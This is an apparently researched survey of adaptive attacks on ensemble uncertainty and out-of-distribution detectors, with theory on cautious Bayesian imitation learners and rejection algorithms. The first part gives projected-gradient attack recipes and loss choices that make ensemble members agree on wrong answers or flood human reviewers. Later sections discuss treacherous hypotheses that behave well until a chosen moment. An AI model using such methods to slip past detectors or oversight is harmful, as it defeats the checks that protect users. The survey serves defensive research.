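# Adaptive attacks on ensemble-based uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection

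## How ensembles signal uncertainty, and what an attacker tries to do

An ensemble combines the predictions of several machine learning models, called members, that perform the same task. Practitioners first adopted ensembles because the combined prediction tends to be more accurate than a single model's, and they now also use them to flag unfamiliar inputs. When the members disagree about an input, it may be unlike anything in the training data, and the system can decline to predict or pass the case to a person. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a review of the field, describes ensembles of neural networks as the "de facto gold standard" for estimating uncertainty, based on several independent benchmarks. Those benchmarks take their inputs from existing datasets, and good results on them need not carry over to the harder test of an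 attacker who chooses inputs to make the members agree.

The standard recipe for a deep ensemble comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It trains *M* neural networks separately on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and data order, and averages their predicted probabilities. The recommended default is five networks. Older ensemble methods often trained each model on a different random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse and that random starts provided enough variety.

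The members of an ensemble all fit the same labels on the training data, but nothing forces them to extrapolate in the same way elsewhere, so their disagreement can be read as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty, the sampling of the dataset and the randomness of training. A deep ensemble measures the second, which was larger in the paper's experiments. This helps explain why the method works, but if every member learns the same mistake from the shared data, that mistake produces no disagreement.

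### Votes, entropy and mutual information

Suppose member *m* assigns probability $p_m(c \mid x)$ to class *c* on input *x*. The ensemble's prediction is the average,

$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(c \mid x).$$

The simplest score is the share of votes. If $n_c$ of the $M$ members rank class *c* first, its share is $n_c/M$, and a low share for the winning class means the members disagree. Voting ignores confidence, so a member that gives a class probability 0.51 counts as much as one that gives it 0.99.

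Predictive entropy uses the probabilities themselves:

$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_{c} \bar p(c \mid x)\,\log \bar p(c \mid x).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two classes the entropy runs from 0, when the average is certain, to about 0.69, when it is evenly split. It is high when members contradict one another and also when they all agree that the case is a toss-up. The field calls the first kind of uncertainty epistemic (a lack of knowledge that more data could repair) and the second aleatoric (noise in the world that more data would not remove). Mutual information isolates the epistemic part by subtracting the average of the members' own entropies:

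$$I = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m].$$

The mutual information is zero when all members give the same probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. Some detectors instead use the variance of the members' probabilities. Smith and Gal (2018) showed in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that this variance is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information.

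Five members and two classes, A and B, are enough to show how the scores come apart.

| Probability each member gives to A | Votes for A | Average | Predictive entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five give 0.6 | 5 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Three give 0.99, two give 0.01 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Three give 0.6, two give 0.4 | 3 of 5 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
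| All five give 0.99, but the truth is B | 5 of 5 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is nearly the same in the first row, where the members are all unsure, as in the second, where they openly disagree, but mutual information differs sharply between the two. The third row shows a weakness of mutual information that Gillis and Trappenberg also discuss. When members lean different ways but none is sure, the score stays close to zero even though the vote is split. In the last row, every score indicates low uncertainty but the members agree on a wrong answer, which is the outcome the attacker wants.

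An attacker can lower all three uncertainty scores with a single objective, which is to drive the averaged prediction high enough on a wrong class. No member's entropy can be negative, so the mutual information can never exceed the predictive entropy. As Smith and Gal point out, a confident averaged prediction is therefore sufficient to make the mutual information low as well. A high enough average also makes the votes unanimous. If five members average more than 0.9 on a class, each of them must give it more than 0.5, because the other four can contribute at most 1 apiece.

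### From a score to a decision

The system rejects an input when its score exceeds a threshold, which operators usually tune on ordinary data. A threshold of 0.3 nats on predictive entropy would reject the first three rows of the table and accept the fourth. The same threshold on mutual information would reject only the second row. The attacker only has to bring the score below the threshold. With two classes, an average probability of about 0.91 for one class is enough to pass the entropy threshold.

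Researchers usually test such detectors on a mix of familiar inputs and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, OOD inputs tend to score lower than familiar ones. This kind of reversal can happen under attack, so *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) includes results for both possibilities, that attacked images have more uncertainty than the originals and that they have less. Epistemic measures were worse at detecting the attacked images than measures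 of total or aleatoric uncertainty, which the paper describes as somewhat surprising.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection measures a detector at a single threshold, set so that it flags 95% of OOD inputs. The rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags by mistake at that threshold. Some papers define it differently, which matters when comparing their results. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats familiar inputs as the positive class, so its figure is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

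AUROC averages performance over every possible threshold, but a working detector uses only one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, found that some detectors ranked anomalies well but struggled to cross their calibrated threshold in time. AUROC and the false-positive rate can also give different impressions of an attack. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an intense attack on a detector built to resist attacks doubled the false-positive rate and lowered AUROC by 6.72%. A more basic limitation of both metrics is that they describe inputs drawn at random, while an attacker who can search needs only one input that passes.

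### What the attacker may change and know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a model err. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the usual definition, in which the attacker starts from an input *x* with true label *y* and looks for a nearby $x'$ that the model *f* gets wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds with any error, $f(x') \neq y$, while a targeted attack must make the model output a class *t* of the attacker's choosing. The distinction matters for ensembles because, when there are many classes, an untargeted attack may leave the members predicting different wrong classes, which raises the mutual information and reveals the attack. A targeted attack pushes all the members toward the same wrong class.

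Defining "nearby" requires a way of measuring distance and a limit on that distance, called the perturbation budget, epsilon. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, epsilon limits the change to any single pixel, while under the $\ell_2$ norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A robustness figure means little without its budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which would defeat any classifier.

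Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, its weights and anything else the attack requires. A black-box attacker lacks these and must either query the model and work from its outputs, or build the attack on a substitute model, in which case it may not transfer. Mądry and colleagues compared white-box and transferred attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using a network they had trained to resist attack. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. A seven-step white-box attack reduced this to 50.0%, and the same attack computed on an independently trained copy of the network reduced it to 64.2%. The members of a deep ensemble are also independently trained copies of one another, so this gap bears directly on how much protection an ensemble might offer.

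*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) defines a static adversary as one who is unaware of any defence and uses existing methods unchanged, and an adaptive adversary as one who knows the defence and tailors the attack to it. An attacker who has full access to a classifier's weights but ignores the disagreement detector beside it is white-box with respect to the classifier and static with respect to the detector. Many early evaluations of detectors used this kind of attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds to the definition that an adaptive attack comes after the defence is complete, and that the attacker gets another turn if the defenders then change something. It also recommends trying several attacks and counting the one that worked best for each image, since a real attacker would use whichever succeeds.

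A defence that withstands an attack labelled "adaptive" may still be breakable. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already faced some adaptive evaluation, and got around every one.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks in this literature are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard test. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, whereas PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, typically to increase a loss. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it works as follows.

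1. Choose a loss $L$ that grows as the attack gets closer to success. For a plain misclassification this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label.
2. Start from a random point within epsilon of the original input.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the loss.
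4. Move every pixel by a small fixed step, alpha, in that direction.
5. Project: pull any pixel that has strayed more than epsilon from its original value back to the limit, and keep it within the legal range of pixel values.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times, then perhaps start again from another random point and keep the best result.

In symbols, the update is

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

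On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel that begins at 0.50 can then end anywhere between 0.20 and 0.80. If the random start puts it at 0.62 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it reaches 0.80 after 18 steps and the projection holds it there. A defence may look strong against a short attack only because the attack is weak. Their hardened MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from a single start, but 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

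Nothing in the procedure requires a single model. To attack an ensemble, the attacker differentiates through the averaged prediction, which takes one gradient computation per member. The delicate choice is the loss, which Tramèr and colleagues call the key component of any adaptive attack. Suppose the attacker maximises the logarithm of the average probability of a target class *t*. The gradient is then

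$$\nabla \log \bar p(t) = \sum_{m} w_m \nabla \log p_m(t), \qquad w_m = \frac{p_m(t)}{\sum_j p_j(t)}.$$

When an attacker maximises the ensemble's average probability for a target class, members that already favour the target receive most of the weight in the gradient. A member that gives the target almost no probability barely influences the step, even though it is the one still causing the disagreement. Summing the members' separate log-probabilities removes this imbalance. A vote count stays flat until a member switches sides, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it. The attacker can instead optimise the underlying probabilities, which vary smoothly, and check the votes afterwards, so a detector gains little by merely hiding its gradient.

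### Three aims

The attacker's loss function depends on the attacker's goal, and research on uncertainty under attack covers three goals that are easy to confuse.

The most familiar goal is a confident wrong label. An attack that targets only the label may also lower the uncertainty score substantially, because probabilities sum to one and pushing a wrong class towards certainty therefore lowers the entropy. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports this pattern for CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. Three strong white-box attacks, with a budget of only 1/255 of the pixel range, reduced both accuracy and predictive entropy on most of 16 datasets. CLIP is a single model, so the result does not directly measure disagreement between ensemble members. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) found a similar problem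 in another family of single networks, which output a distribution over predictions. Their uncertainty no longer reliably indicated whether a label was correct, even under attacks that did not target the uncertainty.

A second aim is to make an OOD input pass as familiar. The input may have no correct label, as with a photograph of a lorry given to a system that sorts handwritten digits, so the attacker minimises the detector's score directly. Sometimes there is no perturbation budget either, because the input doesn't have to resemble anything. Smith and Gal discuss "fooling images", meaningless pictures far from all training data that networks still classify with confidence. The choice of score matters more here than for a confident wrong label. To pass a threshold on predictive entropy, the attacker must make the ensemble's average prediction confident, but to pass one on mutual information,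 it is enough to make the members equally unsure, as in the first row of the table. The attacker can also use the same method in reverse, making familiar inputs look foreign until false alarms make the detector useless.

Finally, the attacker may falsify only the confidence and leave the predicted label unchanged. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) introduced an attack that raises confidence where the model is wrong and lowers it where the model is right. Monitoring accuracy doesn't reveal the attack, but the system begins to reject correct predictions and accept wrong ones. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) distinguishes between over-confidence and under-confidence attacks. Defending against one can leave a model open to the other. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025),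 models trained to address only over-confidence were more sensitive to an attack that lowered their confidence. Against an ensemble, an under-confidence attack makes the members disagree on inputs they would otherwise classify correctly, and each of these inputs then needs human review.

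## Theory: what a Bayesian mixture guarantees on every input, and what a small ensemble loses

To evade a disagreement detector, an attacker needs an input on which the ensemble members agree and are wrong. No such input exists for a learner that compares the predictions of every hypothesis the evidence leaves plausible and asks for help when they differ, provided that one of those hypotheses is correct. That is a strong assumption, but when it holds, the guarantee applies whatever the attacker knows and however large the perturbation budget.

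Theorists in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, want this kind of guarantee because good average accuracy does not rule out a hypothesis that predicts well until a chosen moment and then errs. Training selects a hypothesis for its predictions so far, and until that moment this one has the same record as a reliable one. A test set of ordinary inputs is unlikely to contain the moment. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) proposed that a learner should ask for help whenever plausible models disagree. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave an example of the danger. A model might simulate an alien civilisation that realises it is in a simulation, predicts well so that training selects the model, and later turns on the model's users.

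Such hypotheses are hard to rule out even in principle. A Bayesian mixture weights each hypothesis in a set by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data so far, and predicts with the weighted average. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed how hypotheses of this kind keep weight in the average. For any hypothesis written as a computer program, and any event that has not happened yet, another program can copy the original until the event occurs and follow a different policy afterwards. If describing the event and the new policy takes Δ extra bits, and the prior halves the weight for every extra bit, the copy starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight, which is about a millionth for 20 extra bits. The two programs make identical predictions until the event, so no earlier data can change that ratio.

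A millionth would be harmless if the system only sampled from the mixture, but an optimiser can find it. In an experiment in the same paper, a reinforcement-learning agent played a teacher in a text conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The language model Mixtral stood in for the imitator. The agent could depart from Mixtral by only a fixed total amount per conversation, measured as KL divergence, which is the average evidence that the agent rather than Mixtral produced the text. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent switched to saying nothing. The switch added divergence at the start, but staying silent then added almost none. An automated judge preferred conversations from the unmodified model 88.7% of the time. Mixtral is a single network and not an explicit mixture, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism without testing the theorem.

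### A learner that takes the minimum

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replaced the average with a minimum. Their learner tries to imitate a person, called the demonstrator. At each step it either acts on its own or queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action. For a classifier, the actions are the labels and the demonstrator is whoever would otherwise label the case by hand. The environment never restarts, and future inputs need not resemble past ones.

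The learner begins with a finite or countable set of policies, each a candidate description of the demonstrator. A policy π assigns a probability to every action given the history so far, and has a prior weight $w(\pi)$. After each query, the learner multiplies every policy's weight by the probability which that policy gave to the demonstrator's choice, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its own actions do not count as evidence. Writing $h$ for the history and $Q$ for the past steps on which it queried, the posterior is

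$$w(\pi \mid h) \propto w(\pi)\prod_{k \in Q} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k}).$$

The learner then ranks the policies from heaviest to lightest. Policy *n* stays in the top set, the group that the learner takes seriously, if its weight is at least alpha times the summed weight of policies 1 to *n*:

$$w(\pi_n \mid h) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m \mid h).$$

For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability. The minima usually sum to less than 1, and the learner queries with whatever is left over:

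$$\theta = 1 - \sum_{a} \min_{\pi \in \text{top set}} \pi(a \mid h).$$

Four policies with an alpha of 0.1 show how the cut works.

| Policy | Weight | Summed weight down to this rank | Ratio | In the top set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | yes |
| P2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | yes |
| P3 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.091 | no |
| P4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | no |

Suppose there are two possible actions, A and B, and P1 gives A a probability of 0.9 while P2 gives it 0.2. The learner takes A with probability 0.2, takes B with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.7. An average of P1 and P2, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1, would take A with probability 0.67 and never query. If alpha were 0.05, P3 would join the top set. If P3 then gave A zero probability, the learner would never take A on its own and would query with probability 0.9.

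When an action's probability is the minimum over the top set, adding a deceptive hypothesis to that set can lower the probability but never raise it, so the worst direct result is an unnecessary query. The demonstrator's answer is then evidence against the hypothesis that caused the query. If the probabilities were averaged instead, the same hypothesis would add probability to the harmful action.

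Averaging can also hide disagreement by a single model. Suppose 99 of 100 equally weighted models are certain of one label and the last is certain of another. The average probability of the majority label is 0.99, and both the predictive entropy and the mutual information are about 0.06 nats, so a threshold of 0.3 would accept the input. With an alpha of 0.01 or less, all 100 models stay in the top set and the minimum rule queries every time. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) justifies this kind of caution with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the correct one. When the theories are not equally plausible, the paper weights each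 estimate by the theory's posterior probability before choosing the most cautious.

### What the five theorems establish

All the results in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is in the set with a prior weight $w$ above zero. Theorem 2 shows that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, this policy is in the top set at every step. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a billion, the chance that it is ever missing from the top set is at most one in a thousand.

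The true policy can drop out only if its posterior weight falls below alpha, because the sum in the top-set rule never exceeds 1. As michaelcohen pointed out in the forum discussion, the inverse of that weight does not rise in expectation. The demonstrator's choices come from the true policy, so no other policy can be expected to predict them better. The inverse starts at $1/w$, so by a standard inequality it has at most an $\alpha/w$ chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. This argument depends only on how the demonstrator chooses in each situation, so it holds however the situations arise, even if an attacker selects them.

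Theorem 1 limits the querying. If $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\,(24/w + 12).$$

The cubes of the query probabilities therefore have a finite expected sum, so queries must become rare but may never stop. For example, a query probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and still produce about 2,000 queries in a million steps. The bound applies in every environment, including one built to provoke queries. An attacker who raises the learner's uncertainty also causes it to make queries, which reduce that uncertainty.

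Theorem 3 adds that the learner's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. This result assumes that alpha is smaller than $w$ and is conditional on the true policy never leaving the top set. The error measure is again a sum of cubes, with nearly the same bound as in Theorem 1. A learner that always queried would satisfy Theorem 3 trivially, so the convergence is informative only together with the limit on queries.

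Theorems 4 and 5 compare whole histories and require the environment and the demonstrator to be fair, meaning that an action has the same consequences whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it. An adaptive attacker who reacts to queries breaks this assumption, so only Theorems 1 to 3 still apply.

In a fair environment, Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence between the history that the learner produces and the history that the demonstrator would have produced. The bound grows as $t^{2/3}$ over *t* steps, so the average per step tends to zero. Some divergence is unavoidable because the learner can either choose an action itself or query the demonstrator. If P2 is the true policy in the example above, the learner takes A unaided with probability 0.2, and the demonstrator takes A on 0.2 of the queries. The total probability of A is 0.34, compared with 0.2 for the demonstrator alone. A single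 step can thus multiply an action's probability by at most $1 + \theta$, and Theorem 1 limits how those factors build up.

Theorem 5 applies this to dangerous events. If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, the theorem bounds the probability that the learner causes it while the true policy is in the top set. This upper bound goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the minimum for that action is zero. For events that are merely improbable, the bound shrinks very slowly.

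### From the bounds to a working example

Cohen and colleagues also ran a toy version of the learner. An assistant at a travel agency recommends restaurants to three demanding clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the assistant says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives $3^{12}$, or about half a million, possible policies. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the one the client wants. With an alpha of $10^{-14}$, the learner averaged 486.75 queries over 20 runs of $2^{15}$ (32,768) steps each, and no client quit. A client needs a recommendation on three steps in eight, so the learner asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

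The theorems do not come close to predicting this. If every policy starts with equal weight, Theorem 2 limits the chance of losing the true policy to about five in a billion. But the right-hand side of Theorem 1 is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. With the same values and run length, Theorem 5 gives a bound below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than one in $10^{10^{19}}$. The paper calls the cubic dependence on alpha unfortunate and leaves open whether a better proof would remove it. The theory shows that the learner behaves correctly in the long run, but the evidence that it can be practical comes from a small problem in which the set of policies contained the true one by construction.

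### Why agreement implies correctness

The claim that matters most for attacks is what Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) call the unanimity principle in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. It does not depend on the convergence rates, or even on probability. Their system learns to translate questions such as "area of Ohio" into database terms. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a family of possible translation rules that includes the true rule $M^*$, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of rules in $\mathcal{M}$ that reproduce every training example.

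1. If the training labels are correct, the true rule reproduces them, so $M^*$ is in $\mathcal{C}$.
2. Suppose that every rule in $\mathcal{C}$ gives the same output on some input *x*.
3. Then $M^*$ gives that output too, and the output is correct.

The argument assumes nothing about where *x* came from, so even an attacker who knows the rules and the training data and can search indefinitely cannot find an input on which the rules agree and are wrong. The minimum rule gives the probabilistic version of this guarantee. While the true policy is in the top set, the minimum for any action is at most the true policy's probability for that action.

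Suppose an attacker produces a unanimous error, an input on which all members of an ensemble of neural networks confidently give the same wrong answer. No member is correct on that input, so the ensemble did not contain a correct hypothesis. The theorem guarantees that agreement implies correctness only for sets that do contain one, so the attack is not a counterexample to it. For the same reason, the theorem cannot be cited in the ensemble's defence.

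For any single input, the argument requires only that at least one member be right on that input, which is less than the theorems assume. The correct member can differ from input to input. A group of imperfect models could therefore in principle compensate for one another's errors, as long as they never all gave the same wrong answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attacker can make them do so.

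Khani and colleagues tested unanimous prediction on noisy artificial data from an adversarial distribution, where their assumptions held, and it never gave a wrong answer. It also gave no wrong answers on GeoQuery, a standard set of questions about American geography that violates those assumptions, although it recovered only 59% of the full translations. The GeoQuery result is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it, and nobody searched for inputs that would break the system.

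The method can also allow for corrupted training labels if the designer sets a limit on how many an adversary may have changed. The system then keeps every rule that makes at most that many mistakes on the training data. A larger limit gives more protection but keeps more rules, which agree on fewer inputs, so the system answers less often. Lowering alpha in the imitation learner makes a similar tradeoff.

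### The price in queries and computation

Consulting every plausible hypothesis can take many queries. In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case with *N* hypotheses, one of them correct, and *N* decisions. On one decision, all the incorrect hypotheses output the same catastrophic action and only the correct one differs. On each of the others, a single incorrect hypothesis outputs a wrong answer and the rest output the right one. The learner cannot tell which kind of decision it faces, because one hypothesis always disagrees with all the others, so it has to query every time. The number of queries then grows as one over the prior probability of the correct hypothesis, and Christiano thought this prior was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a realistic model of a person. Cohen accepted the example but thought it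 implausible that errors would be spread out so perfectly, because usually many hypotheses fail at once and each query then removes a large share of the wrong ones.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, replied with a sketch that separates malign hypotheses, which would cause harm, from merely mistaken ones. The sketch assumes that there are two actions, every hypothesis is deterministic, the true hypothesis has prior weight of at least δ, and the malign ones together weigh at most ε. The learner adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses behind each action. It takes an action if that action's weight exceeds the other's by more than ε or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other, and otherwise it queries. While the surviving weight is well above ε, each query removes about half of it. After that, each query removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ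 or more, so the total is roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$. With ε at 0.01 and δ at one in a million, that is about 10,000 queries, nearly all from the second term. Christiano agreed that this settled the count for deterministic people, but he thought ε/δ might be $2^{100}$ or more, because in a model a trillion bits long an honest version could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Cohen expected the reverse, since a treacherous model must compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program's subroutines are not always simpler than the program. He also objected that efficient learning algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time, in which case the method would multiply the computation for each prediction by ε/δ. Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm need not run every hypothesis and can probably consider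 several plausible ones. Neither side had measured the ratio.

### What five networks lack

A deep ensemble resembles the top set but takes less compute. It keeps a few models that fit the data and raises an alarm when their predictions differ. However, the guarantee depends on several properties that five networks with different random starts do not have.

A small ensemble of neural networks does not satisfy realizability, the theorem's assumption that one of the hypotheses is correct. A network that is right on every input has no adversarial examples, and attackers routinely find them for individual networks. Even the network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against attack was wrong on half of the attacked photographs. An ensemble of five such networks contains no correct hypothesis, and at best it satisfies the weaker condition that at least one network is right on each input. Cohen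 and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many realistic settings, and they hope that a close approximation to the demonstrator would preserve most of the safety. How much it preserves depends on how closeness is measured. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the data are independent draws from one source, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. Relative entropy is an average over the data source, so a theory can be close to the truth by this measure and still be badly wrong on the one input that an attacker finds.

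The networks also have no Bayesian weights. An ensemble counts them all equally, whatever their prior plausibility. With five equal weights, the lowest-ranked network has a ratio of 0.2, so the top-set rule keeps all five for any alpha up to 0.2. The ensemble has no prior weight on the truth from which to choose alpha. That choice is difficult even in the original setting, where Cohen and colleagues offer no general guidance. Some guarantees need no prior. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes instead that some of the models are safe, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that the helper's policy belongs to a learnable class.

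Breadth is harder to judge, because it doesn't depend only on the number of members. Khani and colleagues can test whether an infinite set of linear rules agrees on an input by comparing just two of them. If the whole set does not agree, two suitably random members agree with probability zero. But the proof fixes the test inputs before it draws the two rules. An attacker who sees the rules first, and can vary the input continuously, may be able to find an input on which the two happen to agree. Gradient attacks on an ensemble search for essentially this kind of input. For example, if one rule gives two unfamiliar features the weights 1 and 2, and the other gives them 2 and 1.5, an input with one unit of the first feature and two of the second scores 5 under both. A third rule that fits the training data equally well might score it 2. Such a coincidence between random rules is vanishingly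 unlikely when the features are word counts, which are whole numbers, but pixels allow much finer adjustment.

There is no comparable proof for neural networks that a few samples represent the whole set, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Kosoy suggested that random starts, or extra noise during training, might produce something like the most plausible models in the posterior. In the discussion under michaelcohen's post, Evan Hubinger objected that networks from the same training process are likely to behave in highly correlated ways, and that the variation between them seems to shrink as they grow. Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe an ensemble as a possible step towards approximating the top set. But they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant modes of the posterior (the separate clusters of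 plausible explanations), and using five random starts does not provide such an argument.

Theorem 2 has no counterpart for a fixed ensemble. The Bayesian learner starts with the true policy in its set and discards policies by a rule that almost certainly keeps it, whereas training an ensemble produces five models from a vast space with no assurance that any of them is correct. A deployed ensemble also usually doesn't learn from its queries, so an input that makes its members disagree will keep doing so, and an attacker can reuse it indefinitely to flood the reviewers. Replacing the average with the minimum would make an ensemble more cautious with almost no extra computation, but it would not fix these problems. If all five members give 0.99 to the same wrong label, the minimum is also 0.99 and the system does not send the input to a reviewer.

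A single network can be trained to approximate the mixture's predictions, which avoids storing many hypotheses. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a safety argument for such a predictor, which would estimate the probability of harm before a system acts. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and that nothing in training favors such a rare pattern. The safety claim is relative to the Bayesian posterior, which can be wrong if the data are thin, the prior is bad or the truth is missing from the model class. The paper also excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. An attacker who controls the input can exploit such a mistake, because one underestimate in the right place is enough to do damage.

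## Theory: when can a learner safely decline to answer?

The Bayesian minimum rule limits both errors and queries in the long run, but it needs a prior over hypotheses and a person to answer the queries. Several other theorems need no prior, and some of them let the attacker choose any input, with no perturbation budget. They limit errors on the inputs the learner answers and refusals on ordinary inputs, but they do not penalise the learner for declining an input the attacker supplied.

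### Rejectron: searching a batch for disagreement

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee of this kind for yes-or-no labels. They assume the true labelling rule *f* belongs to a known class of rules. The class's VC dimension *d*, a measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds on a line and 2 for intervals.

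The learner receives *n* labelled training inputs from an ordinary source and picks a rule *h* that fits them all. The attacker, who knows the data, *f*, *h* and the algorithm, then takes a fresh batch of *n* inputs from the same source and replaces any number of them with any inputs they choose. The learner sees the altered batch without labels and uses an algorithm called Rejectron to decide where to trust *h*.

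1. Accept every input to begin with.
2. Search the class for a rule *c* that agrees with *h* on all the training inputs and differs from it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If *c* and *h* differ on more than a fraction ε of the batch, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with *h*.

An ordinary training routine can do the search. It receives *n* + 1 copies of each training input with the correct label, plus one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite of *h*'s label. The rule with the fewest errors on this artificial dataset is the one required in step 2. Each pass rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε passes.

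The true rule is itself a candidate in the search, and this is what limits the errors. If *h* were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch among the accepted inputs, then *f* would agree with *h* on the training data and differ from it on all of those inputs, so the algorithm could not have stopped. Refusals stay rare because Rejectron never rejects a training input, and untouched test inputs come from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of errors in the altered batch and the fraction of the original batch that the learner would reject are both at most

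$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For an interval, with 100,000 training inputs and a δ of 0.01, this bound is about 2.7%. The theorem allows roughly 2,700 wrong answers in a batch of 100,000, so an attacker who needs only one error may still succeed. When training and test inputs come from the same source, the error shrinks roughly as $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that when the sources differ, the slower rate of $\sqrt{d/n}$ is unavoidable, and that a large training set cannot make up for a small test batch.

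The unlabelled batch is essential because an attacker who finds one input that *h* gets wrong can fill the batch with copies of it. A learner that judges each input separately will accept either all of the copies or none. In a batch, the copies form a cluster that another rule can relabel without contradicting the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a variant called URejectron against this attack on handwritten letters. URejectron searches for two rules that disagree and needs no training labels. It kept high accuracy, and most of what it rejected was adversarial.

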